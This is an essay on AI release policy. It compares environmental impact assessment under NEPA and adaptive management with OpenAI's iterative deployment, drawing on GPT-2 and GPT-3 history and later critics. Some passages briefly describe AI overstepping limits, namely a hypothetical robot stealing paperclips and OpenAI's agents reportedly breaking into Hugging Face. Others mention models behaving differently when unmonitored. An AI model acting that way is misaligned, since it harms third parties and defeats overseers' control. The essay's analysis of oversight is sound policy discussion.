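# Adaptive management and iterative deployment as alternatives to up-front AI assessment

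## Prediction before a decision and learning after it

Adaptive management and iterative deployment are methods of acting before anyone fully knows the consequences, then watching what happens and correcting course. Ecologists and resource managers developed adaptive management for forests, rivers and wildlife. OpenAI uses the term iterative deployment for its way of releasing AI. In up-front assessment, the decision-maker instead finishes a study of likely effects before deciding whether to proceed. US federal agencies have had to make such studies for more than fifty years and have also tried to add learning to them, so their experience is a useful comparison for AI.

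### What US law requires before a decision

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) dates from 1 January 1970 and binds every federal agency. When an agency proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, its officials must first write a detailed statement, known as an environmental impact statement (EIS). Congress rewrote the list of contents in 2023. Under the current U.S. Code the statement must cover:

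- the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the action;
- the adverse effects that the agency cannot avoid if it goes ahead;
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including an analysis of doing nothing;
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources".

The agency must also consult other agencies with relevant expertise and make the statement and those agencies' comments public. The last item on the list covers resources the agency uses up permanently, such as land under a reservoir. It covered resources of every kind until 2023, when Congress limited it to "Federal" resources.

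In a case about a proposed ski resort, the Supreme Court settled how far such a statement binds the agency that writes it. In 1978 a company called Methow Recreation applied to the Forest Service for a permit to develop Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in Washington State. The Service's EIS ran to almost 150 pages and compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts for 10,500 skiers at a time. The state's game department put the mule deer herd in the affected area at more than 30,000 and warned that over half could disappear. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15 per cent. Most of the damage would come from houses and businesses that private owners would build in the valley below, and the EIS only outlined how the county and the state might limit this development. The Service approved a 16-lift resort for 8,200 skiers, and four local and environmental groups challenged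 the decision.

They won in the Court of Appeals, which held that the Service had to act to reduce the harm, set out a detailed plan for doing so, and analyse the worst case if it could not properly estimate the effect on the deer. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a unanimous Supreme Court rejected all three requirements. Justice Stevens wrote that the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, so long as it had first studied and disclosed the effects, because NEPA prohibits only "uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action". He still expected the procedure to influence decisions, because officials would learn of serious effects before committing resources and critics would have a published text to respond to. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, is more pessimistic. It concludes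 that environmental impact assessment has rarely produced the rational advance decisions it promised and that much of it has become mere procedure.

The Methow opinion also dealt with how an agency should handle missing information. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversees NEPA, had once required a worst-case analysis wherever important information was missing. It dropped that rule in 1986 because it judged that the rule overemphasised highly speculative harms. CEQ instead required agencies to summarise the existing credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects using generally accepted methods, though they still had to describe a remote outcome if it would be severe.

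The courts have since lightened the duty further. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that judges should defer substantially to agencies, and that agencies need not analyse upstream or downstream effects that are separate in time or place from the project or outside the agency's control (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025). Congress may go further. The Senate passed a permitting bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, but the House had not acted by early December, when Holland & Knight published *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The version before the Senate in mid-November would generally require courts to send a NEPA violation back to the agency instead of blocking the project (Legal 500, *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation*, 2026).

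### The same statement for an AI model

NEPA binds federal agencies, so a private company that releases an AI model ordinarily owes no such document. Its list of contents still suits a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day) quite well. The foreseeable effects would include what the model can do for someone with bad intentions, how it behaves unsupervised, and how it is likely to affect people who use it or compete with it for work. Under unavoidable effects, the developer would state what remains after its safeguards, for instance how often testers still talked the model into giving help that it should refuse. The alternatives would be a later release, a release to fewer people or with fewer tools, and no release. The developer would also have to count the losses from not releasing the model, such as medical or scientific uses that nobody would get. The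 fourth item would compare the immediate gains with slower changes, for example in what students bother to learn. The fifth would list the steps that the company cannot reverse, starting with publication of the model itself.

Environmental review fits AI poorly in both scope and evidence. Even for a ski resort, which has a fixed site, most of the expected harm to the deer came from what other people would do nearby. Nearly all of an AI model's effects come from what other people do with it, so a developer who drew the boundary of the study where *Seven County* now lets agencies draw it could leave out most of them. Wildlife officials in Washington had herd numbers and hunting records, yet two competent agencies still gave figures that differed more than threefold. For a capability that no earlier model had, there may be very little "existing credible scientific evidence," and a developer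 who followed CEQ's 1986 rule could write a short, calm paragraph about a grave danger. The older worst-case rule would have led the same developer to write a frightening paragraph on hardly better evidence.

### The vocabulary of learning after the decision

Adaptive management means acting under uncertainty with stated goals, monitoring the results and adjusting the action. *Adaptive Management and NEPA* (Glicksman and Page, 2022) contrasts this with NEPA's demand that agencies predict harm before they commit to an action, because adaptive management assumes that one-time predictions about a changing system will fail. The paper recommends that plans contain triggers, which are measured thresholds, fixed in advance, that oblige the decision-maker to take a stated action. For example, a plan might require a resort to close its upper slopes if the winter deer count falls below a certain number.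 Without triggers, a manager could monitor the herd's decline for years without being obliged to act.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes iterative deployment as releasing successive systems early and learning from their use how to make the next ones safer. In a staged release, the developer widens access to a single system step by step. A company can do one without the other. For example, it deploys iteratively but without stages if it gives each new model to the whole public on the first day and studies the complaints before building the next. A company that limits a model to a few testers for a year, then applies no lessons from it to the next model, has staged the release without deploying iteratively.

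Both practices depend on post-deployment monitoring, the collection of evidence on how a released system behaves, how people use it and how it affects them. Monitoring changes nothing unless somebody acts on the evidence, for example with a rollback, in which the developer withdraws a released model or update and restores the earlier state.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A developer would normally prepare one before release, as with an impact statement. But an agency can publish an EIS that predicts serious harm and still go ahead, as Stevens's remark about the deer shows, whereas a developer who cannot support the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe has no safety case. Because a safety case covers only the stated use, a careful developer rewrites it whenever the use changes. For example, a safety case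 for a model that answers questions about tax does not cover the same model once it can operate a bank account.

### What a developer can take back

Access to AI models comes in levels, and companies often move through them in order. The table shows who can use the model at each level and how much of the release the developer can reverse.

| Rung | Who can use the model | What the developer can withdraw | What it cannot recover |
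|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff and software | The model, its accounts and its permissions | Actions that the model has already taken, such as faulty code that others now rely on |
| Selected testers | Outside experts or trusted customers | Each tester's access | What testers have learned or saved |
| Paid interface | Businesses and programmers who send requests to the developer's servers | One customer's access, a single feature or the whole model | Output already in circulation; customers' products that depend on the model |
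| Public product | Anyone with an account | The model or an update, for all users at once | The habits and attachments of users |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Only the copy on its own site | Every other copy, and every altered version |

On the first four rungs, the model runs on machines that the developer controls, so withdrawing it is technically simple, but withdrawal breaks more products, angers more customers and loses more income at each higher rung. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then copy, run and modify them, and the developer can't recall those copies. OpenAI therefore holds that before releasing weights, a company should consider how a malicious party could alter the model, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples).

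Wider release also brings more evidence, up to a point. Millions of users try many things that ten testers would not think of. With open weights, the developer loses sight of most use because the model runs on other people's computers, but independent researchers can examine it more freely than any paid interface allows. OpenAI has widened access at different speeds. It initially held back GPT‑2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. It now attributes that caution to an older view that very powerful AI would arrive in a single jump. For future models whose risks look unacceptable, it mentions secure test settings, constrained environments, access for trusted users only, and releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

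### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that people can still control a technology in its early stages, but know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Many effects do not exist until large numbers of people use the technology and arrange their lives around it, and the same process creates firms, workers and customers with a stake in keeping it as it is.

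Suppose a company has built a chatbot that remembers its users and talks to them like a friend. Before release, the company can easily change any part of the design. Its testers spend a few hours with the chatbot and notice nothing wrong, since emotional dependence takes months to develop and perhaps affects one user in a hundred. A year later, with fifty million users, the company can see the problem clearly in its records. By then the affected users would be distraught if the chatbot's manner changed, and the company depends on their subscriptions. Up-front assessment addresses the control side of this dilemma by forcing a decision while the company can still choose freely, and iterative deployment addresses the knowledge side. Staged release is meant to address both by having the company give the chatbot to ten thousand volunteers for six months before deciding. This works to the extent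 that the volunteers resemble the fifty million users and the harm appears within six months.

Collingridge's best-known remedy for the difficulty of controlling technology was corrigibility, which means preferring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers reduce this to monitoring and a constant search for error. They say these writers neglect his advice to keep alternatives available, choose designs that perform tolerably even when forecasts are wrong, and stop any one technology from becoming entrenched. Collingridge also thought many small units were easier to correct than a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits this advice poorly, because a handful of companies spend enormous sums on a few models. Even a developer that monitors its chatbot very well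 can make it harder to correct by encouraging millions of people and thousands of firms to depend on it.

Experience since 1980 has made the dilemma less severe but has not removed it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews that experience and finds that societies have coped well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. People can predict the effects of a new factory's sulphur emissions, for example, without fully understanding the factory. Societies have also coped well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where engineers could build in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. The harder cases include newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to belong mostly with these. If a model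 helps someone make a known poison, however, the chemistry is already understood, and a developer can study that danger before release as well as after. A chatbot's effect on lonely people is much closer to the harder cases.

The same article draws on work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody is sure how large a catch the stock can bear. They argue that political pressure repeatedly leads managers to interpret this uncertainty optimistically and allow a bigger catch. Better information may not help when decision-makers have strong reasons to interpret it optimistically.

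### Where the positions part

Those who favour up-front assessment want the developer to study the likely effects, compare alternatives and publish the results before it decides, while it is still easy to refuse. Some would go beyond NEPA's model and make release conditional on a safety case. Advocates of iterative deployment answer that the effects of a general-purpose technology come from its interaction with the world, so developers learn more, and more safely, from a series of modest releases than from a long study followed by one large release. Adaptive management falls between the two. It keeps the prior study but treats it as a forecast, to be tested by monitoring and enforced by triggers. Practice already combines these approaches. OpenAI evaluates its models both before and after release, and the Forest Service's permit for Sandy Butte did not allow construction to begin until the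 Service had done a further environmental analysis and approved a detailed plan.

The disagreement comes down to four points. The first is whether use reveals what earlier study misses. The case for learning by deploying is much weaker if a competent test would have found most of the harms that surface after release. If those harms depend on scale and time, no amount of testing can replace use. The second is whether monitoring leads to correction. The defence of iterative deployment assumes that a developer who sees harm will act on it, even against its own interests, and the fisheries argument gives a reason to doubt this.

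The third is irreversibility. Learning from mistakes requires being able to survive and undo them, which may not be possible after a model's weights are released openly or after a single catastrophe. The positions differ over how many AI decisions are irreversible and how early a developer could recognise them. The last is whether harm can occur before release. Both camps treat release as the decision that matters, but a company's staff may use a capable model internally for months before release, and it can do damage before an assessor has finished the study or any customer has complained.

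## The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI set out its defence of iterative deployment in March 2025. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, arrived in the single jump that OpenAI once expected, the company argues, people could only practise for the day by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to deserve. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Laid out in steps, the argument is:

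1. AI improves continuously, so each system resembles the one before it.
2. Theory and laboratory experiments cannot reveal every way in which a system will fail or people will misuse it.
3. Developers who watch people use today's system therefore learn things that help them make the next one safe.
4. Society needs time to adapt, and people adapt by dealing with moderately capable systems before very capable ones arrive.
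5. Developers should therefore release successive systems and learn from each.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 depends on how similar successive systems are, and OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 1.

Smooth progress over the years does not guarantee small differences between releases. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes this point in Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). He says iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he doubts that the changes between OpenAI's systems will be that small.

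Danger can also rise steeply while ability improves smoothly. Suppose breaking into a company's network takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. A developer that had watched only the weakest of these models in use would have a long record of failed attacks and little reason to worry. It could have foreseen the change by measuring success at each step, but it could have done that in a laboratory without releasing anything.

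In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that a safeguard that works on one model may fail on a more capable one, perhaps at the same point where failure becomes much more dangerous. He accepts iterative deployment for present systems, with proper precautions, but only if the developer also uses it to learn when to stop.

### Three benefits with different conditions

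OpenAI says it uses iterative deployment to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands. Deployment could achieve any one of these without achieving the others.

Release brings better information only if harm shows up quickly, the developer can see it, and the lesson still holds for the next model. The developer must also fix the problem before releasing that model. Even then, the argument supports a wide release only if the developer would have learned less from a narrow one.

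Society can adapt between important AI releases only if the gaps are long enough, because schools, courts and banks take years to change their procedures. OpenAI expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and expects the resulting world to differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. On that timetable, institutions would have to adapt faster than they usually do.

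Release can also shorten the time available to prepare. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, which also brought OpenAI capital and helped turn it into a product company. If a release brings the next, stronger system forward by a year, society gets to know the current system sooner but loses a year of preparation. However, legislators and teachers joined the debate sooner because they could try ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) claims this as a benefit, and first-hand experience plausibly persuades people in a way that a technical report does not.

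The claim about earlier benefits would justify release even if nobody learned anything, provided the gains outweighed the harm in the meantime, so it isn't really about safety. It also requires counting harm to people who never use the product. OpenAI's own example from 2022 is fully automated copywriting, which can help content producers while worsening the information available to everyone else.

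These purposes also favour different kinds of release. A developer that wanted only information would often start with a small group it could watch closely. One that cared mostly about adaptation would announce what was coming and proceed slowly, and one that wanted to spread the benefits would release to everyone at once. OpenAI's statement does not rank the purposes, so it gives little guidance when they conflict.

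### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI had already tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It built four versions, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and the larger ones wrote better. Because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, OpenAI released them one at a time over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the process in detail.

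| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Its reasons for withholding the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting text written by GPT-2 |

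Between releases, OpenAI and four partner institutions studied the models, including those not yet public. Researchers at Cornell University showed people GPT-2 news articles that a person had helped select. In one group, 72 per cent judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it generally more cautious. By November, the Cornell team had credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest version.

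Other findings were less reassuring. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest version's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 articles were synthetic and a detector misclassified 5 per cent of both synthetic and human-written articles, it would flag nine or ten synthetic articles and about fifty human-written ones.

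OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 anyway. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and by August more than five groups had told it that they had replicated the model, so withholding it would have protected people less and less. But the evidence on misuse was limited. OpenAI's staff watched public forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, and this talk had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method could miss governments and sophisticated criminals. OpenAI had also said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version might change its plan, but it did not specify which findings or how much misuse would be enough.

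GPT-2's staged release is good evidence for pausing between stages. It is weaker evidence for learning from public use, which mainly revealed benefits, such as code completion and grammar correction. Most of what OpenAI learned about the dangers came from researchers studying the models, in some cases before release. Because OpenAI published the weights at each step, it could not withdraw a model after release, though it could still hold back the next size.

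Even an attempt to hold back the next stage of a release can fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service in 2022. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. The same paper estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### What GPT-3 taught OpenAI

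OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and, from June 2020, gave developers access through a paid interface, beginning with a private trial. It reviewed proposed uses and limited how much text each customer could generate. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had written its rules and built its detection tools mainly for the dangers it had predicted, such as political disinformation and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software. It also reports that OpenAI caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam to promote dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

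OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. Academic safety tests were also a poor guide, because some covered only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions although customers were asking the model to write. OpenAI built its own measures and classifiers, then used them to filter the training data for later models.

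This is the best support for step 3 of the argument, because use changed the measurements, which in turn changed the next model. It also shows that deployment can reveal how common a misuse is, even when the misuse itself was predictable. Spammers were selling dubious medicines long before GPT-3, and a tester who thought like a spammer might well have listed this misuse in advance. OpenAI concedes that it had anticipated some of what it found but not how common it would be. Before release, it is much harder to study how often a misuse will occur than whether it is possible. But OpenAI had not yet published statistics on these incidents, so outsiders could not check which misuses were common, and its figures could only include misuse that its own tools had caught.

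In its 2023 statement, OpenAI turned the experience into a policy. It wrote that it could learn only so much in a laboratory, so it would release systems gradually to a steadily broadening group of people. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it and thought that future systems might need longer. It also asked for regulation so that no company could get ahead by cutting corners. Gradually widening access was then part of its normal practice, whereas the 2025 statement presents limits on who can use a model mainly as a response to unacceptable risks.

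### Miles Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, was a leading author of the GPT-2 report and the account of GPT-3. He praised most of the 2025 statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He wrote on X that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He denied that any of OpenAI's caution came from expecting AGI to arrive in a jump.

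The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain the delay in releasing GPT-2 by the risk of misuse, and describe using findings from smaller versions to decide what to do with larger ones. They also hoped to give the public time to adapt. Two of the three purposes that OpenAI announced in 2025 were therefore already in the 2019 report. OpenAI may have had motives that it left out of the report, but Brundage took part in the discussions and would probably have known about them.

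OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it seems to have edited the passage. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which OpenAI wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2, and the current text has "initially didn't release". The new wording is more accurate, but OpenAI still attributes its caution to the belief in a jump.

Brundage's larger concern was the burden of proof. He thought the passage made worries sound alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". The burden of proof matters most when a developer knows little about a model. If release is the default, the developer has a reason to release the model in order to learn about it from use, but if the developer must first show that the model is acceptably safe, it has a reason to wait.

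OpenAI's statement contains a partial answer. The company writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it may one day face models whose risks are unacceptable even given their benefits. For those it would turn to secure testing or restricted access. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. A company could also publish a model's output, such as a vaccine it had designed, without releasing the model.

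These exceptions make the argument more reasonable, but they don't settle who has to prove what. OpenAI's statement refers to its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, but doesn't itself specify what evidence would move a model from general release to a restricted one. Moreover, a developer can apply an exception only if it recognises the danger before release, and step 2 of the argument is that it will sometimes fail to. The exceptions therefore protect much better against dangers a developer knows to look for, such as help with biological weapons, than against surprises.

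By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had accepted more of the burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Under that rule, uncertainty at a threshold would count against going ahead.

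### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favor learning from experience, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that societies should prepare to withstand and recover from AI's harms instead of relying on forecasts of them, an approach they call resilience. They expect developers and the businesses that use AI to prevent most accidents, partly because unsafe products lose money, with regulators filling the gaps.

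Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of misuse is phishing, in which a criminal sends a persuasive email to trick an employee into giving up a password. A model asked to write such an email cannot distinguish a criminal from a marketing manager. Training the model to refuse would block honest customers, while a determined criminal could split the task into innocent-looking requests. They therefore rely mainly on other defences, such as email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. They also want defenders to have powerful models so that they can find software flaws before attackers do.

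Advocates of iterative deployment also have reason to expect warnings, because organisations test a tool on small matters before they trust it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

OpenAI wants to learn from use so that it can build a safer next model, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that changes to the model can do only so much against misuse. Their argument also doesn't depend on step 1. Even if capability jumped from one model to the next, they would still expect its effects to spread slowly, because hospitals and law firms take a long time to change how they work. In the slides for Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, the transformative effects unfold "over decades". OpenAI expects them to start within a few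 years, which leaves much less time for the adaptation that both positions rely on.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since applied their view to government limits on what companies may release, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). According to a summary by Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, they object that such limits restrict people on the basis of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burden those not directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal processes of government. These are objections to prohibition, so they leave room for the kind of prior study NEPA requires, which forbids nothing. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call for early evidence-gathering, transparency and attempts to identify ethical problems before a technology spreads.

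The resilience argument is strongest for harms that have to get past existing defences, as phishing does. It is weaker for harms that are hard to trace to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and regulators were slow to act. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, objects that gradual effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The paperclip example also assumes that a cautious customer stands between the model and the damage, but there was no such customer when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so a country that relies on it may have released the models without building the defences.

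### The developer's stake in the conclusion

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI sells access to its models and earns more by releasing them than by holding them back, so it would probably find this argument attractive whether or not it was sound. That doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to give OpenAI's endorsement little weight and to rely on the parts that outsiders can check. Mowshowitz regards iterative deployment as "primarily a business case" for OpenAI and every other developer, and thinks it is essentially a coincidence that safety favours the same policy for now.

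In 2022, OpenAI gave evidence of some overlap between safety and usefulness. Its researchers had trained the InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions as part of their work on long-term safety, and customers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. But OpenAI added that safety and usefulness would not always coincide, since more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate, which would cost the company immediate profit. A developer's commercial interest is most likely to distort its judgement in those cases.

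OpenAI's conduct in such cases is mixed. It delayed GPT-4 for six months, and in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". But The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, resigned and said that "the time for trial and error is over". California has also sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's pauses suggest that it does not always put growth first.

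A company can reduce the problem by letting outsiders judge the evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, extensive access to its internal models and records, but OpenAI decides what access each evaluation needs. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, proposed a stronger arrangement for staged releases, in which a neutral board would choose who received early access. Under that arrangement, auditors could publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would deny them access to its next model.

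## The case for assessment before release

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he writes that OpenAI's approach of looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He adds that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay at length).

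Careful study before release also fails sometimes, so the argument for it depends mainly on the growth in scale. Suppose a developer's first model has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million. Each new model can do ten times as much damage as the last, but the developer learns enough from each release to halve the chance of an accident. The expected loss is then $5 million for the second model and $25 million for the third. The developer could truthfully report an improving safety record while the expected loss grew fivefold with each release. Learning from deployment keeps the expected loss from growing only if the chance of an accident falls at least as fast as the possible damage rises.

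Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one human error cannot lead to disaster. He argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had kept aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. He writes that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

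Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* sets out the two changes Robinson asks for. The first is that AI companies rely more on safety experts from other fields. The second is that nobody create systems significantly more capable than today's until new science can ensure that such systems choose safely when nobody is watching. This second demand goes further than assessment before release because it applies to creating the system. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* describes the dispute as one between finding problems after deployment and proving beforehand that a system can be controlled. On that description, Robinson's standard would be much closer to a safety case than to an impact statement.

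The comparison with aviation supports him only in part. Aviation became safe largely by investigating crashes, and Tom's Hardware notes that nuclear engineering also learned from disasters. Regulators also certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, but certification can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing employees, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. Aviation therefore shows how to combine prior approval with monitoring and rollback, and why it is risky to let a manufacturer assess its own aircraft.

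Nuclear engineers can also estimate how often a pump or a valve fails and use this to calculate how often several will fail together. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a model will violate an instruction when its context suggests that nobody is monitoring it. Robinson himself calls the industry's measures of how well its systems match human values "coarse". If he is right, no developer could currently produce the kind of assessment that a nuclear regulator expects. His second demand would then in effect be a halt on significantly more capable systems until the science improves, which he seems willing to accept.

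OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. There is some evidence for this. Constantin reports that in the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. Pusateri said the company was also tightening security in research and testing, training models to do tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators, and using real-time monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

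But the reply is a better defence against the accusation of carelessness than against the criticism of the method. A company can keep its models within what it can safely manage only if it knows that limit beforehand, and OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that theory and laboratory work often cannot reveal it. The shelved launch supports the case for testing before release. Robinson does not propose a licence or any other particular procedure. He thinks the debate should go beyond rules and laws to the culture inside the companies, though he also wants stronger outside incentives for safety.

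### When progress is not smooth

The growth in scale would matter less if each model differed only slightly from the one before, as OpenAI assumes. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He sees no sharp line between AGI and everything else, and he doesn't expect AI to go overnight from nearly useless to improving itself. But he still fears that old safeguards will fail on a new model. His plausible examples of earlier jumps are GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

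Mowshowitz also expects a jump when AI no longer needs a person in the loop. Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each, and software can do nine of them almost instantly. An employee who does the last step herself can now finish ten jobs in the time that one used to take. When a slightly better model can do that step too, her hours no longer limit the output, and the company can run a thousand jobs at once. Going from nine steps to ten is a small improvement on any test, but the amount of unsupervised work may have risen a hundredfold. He thinks competition will push companies to remove people as soon as they stop contributing, even where developers design their products to keep them involved.

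Delay makes this worse when harm grows exponentially. If a type of harm doubles every four months and a government needs a year to respond, the harm will be eight times as large when the response arrives as when officials decided to act. A policy that waits for visible damage will therefore respond late, and Mowshowitz applies this reasoning to GPT-2. The feared misuse did not come, but nobody could have known this in advance, and he warns against concluding that the caution was foolish. He thinks the point of releasing in steps was to test the fear while the developer could still turn the model off. That describes a hosted service better than GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published at every stage. Elsewhere in the essay, Mowshowitz makes this distinction himself, arguing that a developer that keeps control of its model can responsibly release much faster than one that publishes the weights.

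His list of past jumps is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows models quite suddenly letting people do new things but includes no case of safeguards suddenly failing. His claim about the future rests on a plausible mechanism, as does OpenAI's claim that progress will stay smooth enough to learn from. But a developer that prepares for a jump that never comes loses time and money, while one that relies on smooth progress and meets a jump has a released model with the wrong safeguards. The objection also applies to prior study, because a jump that defeats last year's safeguards may also defeat last year's tests.

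### Study before commitments build

Defenders of environmental review have long insisted that it happen early. For decades CEQ's regulations told agencies to prepare an impact statement early enough to contribute to the decision, and not to use it to justify a decision they had already made. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a case about a cargo port on an island in Maine, the federal appeals judge Stephen Breyer wrote that a "bureaucratic steam roller" is difficult to stop once it has started. An agency that has already hired contractors, signed agreements and promised jobs will read a study differently from one that hasn't.

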